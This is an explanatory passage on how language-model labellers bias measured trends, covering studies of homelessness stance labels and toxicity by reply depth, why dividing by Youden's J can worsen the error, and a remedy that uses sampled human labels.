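*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 1,698 texts about homelessness from social media, news and council meetings. On average, the models overstated the share of texts opposing local shelters or housing by 11.5 percentage points and understated the share making factual claims by 30.5. GPT-4.1 overstated opposition by 4.0 points, while a small Qwen model overstated it by 27.4. Among texts that at least three models wrongly labelled as opposition, 32.5% contained a question mark, compared with 9.7% of those rightly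 left unlabelled, and words about housing were also more common. The models seem to have treated these features as signs of opposition. If so, a corpus with more questions would appear more hostile to shelters even if no more of its texts opposed them.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how one such feature led to a wrong conclusion. Earlier research, much of it based on Perspective API, had found that online discussions become more toxic as they go on. Yue and Vance tested whether language models would give the same answers as people, using 1.25 million comments on news sites, each with votes from several people on whether it was toxic. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the human votes, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels.

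The word "you" explains most of the difference. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies address other people more often than opening comments do, so the false-positive rate rises with reply depth. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, about two thirds of the false rise disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the rise steeper.

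The standard correction made it steeper too. Error rates that are the same at every depth multiply a trend by Youden's J, as they do a difference between two corpora, and dividing by J recovers the truth. Haiku's J was about 0.46, and dividing gives 0.93/0.46, or about 2.0 points per level, which is further from the human figure than before. Yue and Vance break the reported trend into parts:

reported trend = J × true trend + trend in the labeller's errors

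Here the first part is 0.46 × (−0.12), or −0.06 points, and the second is about +0.99. Dividing by J restores the first part to −0.12 but also increases the second to about +2.1.

Haiku's labels can still give the right overall share of toxic comments after correction for its error rates. In a 5% sample of the articles, it flagged 22.3% of comments, including 65% of the toxic ones and 18.8% of the others. The corrected share is (0.223 − 0.188)/(0.650 − 0.188) = 7.6%, and the human votes give 7.5%. Average error rates measured on a corpus are enough to correct the share for the whole corpus, but not to compare parts of it that have different error rates.

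Audits of preference data make that kind of comparison. In the earlier example, a one-point difference in specificity produced a false gap of 0.9 points between chosen and rejected responses. Correcting both sets with a shared J of 0.75 would widen that gap to 1.2 points. The bias from the word "you" may not arise in these audits, since Yue and Vance found that the word did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate in conversations with chatbots. Some other feature, such as length or an apology, could have the same effect if it were more common among rejected responses.

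High agreement with human labels does little to prevent a labeller from distorting a trend. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level on these comments. Of seven language models set to flag as many comments as people did, the two that agreed best with the human votes distorted the trend most. The standard correction moved the result further from the human one in 56% of 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and measure.

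Yue and Vance's remedy is to collect human labels for a sample of comments, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. The method then weights each label using its known sampling probability, much as DSL does. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, and with 1,000 to 8,000 labels the intervals were three quarters as wide as DSL's. The simplest version for an auditor with two sets of responses is to draw a random sample from each and measure the labeller's errors separately.
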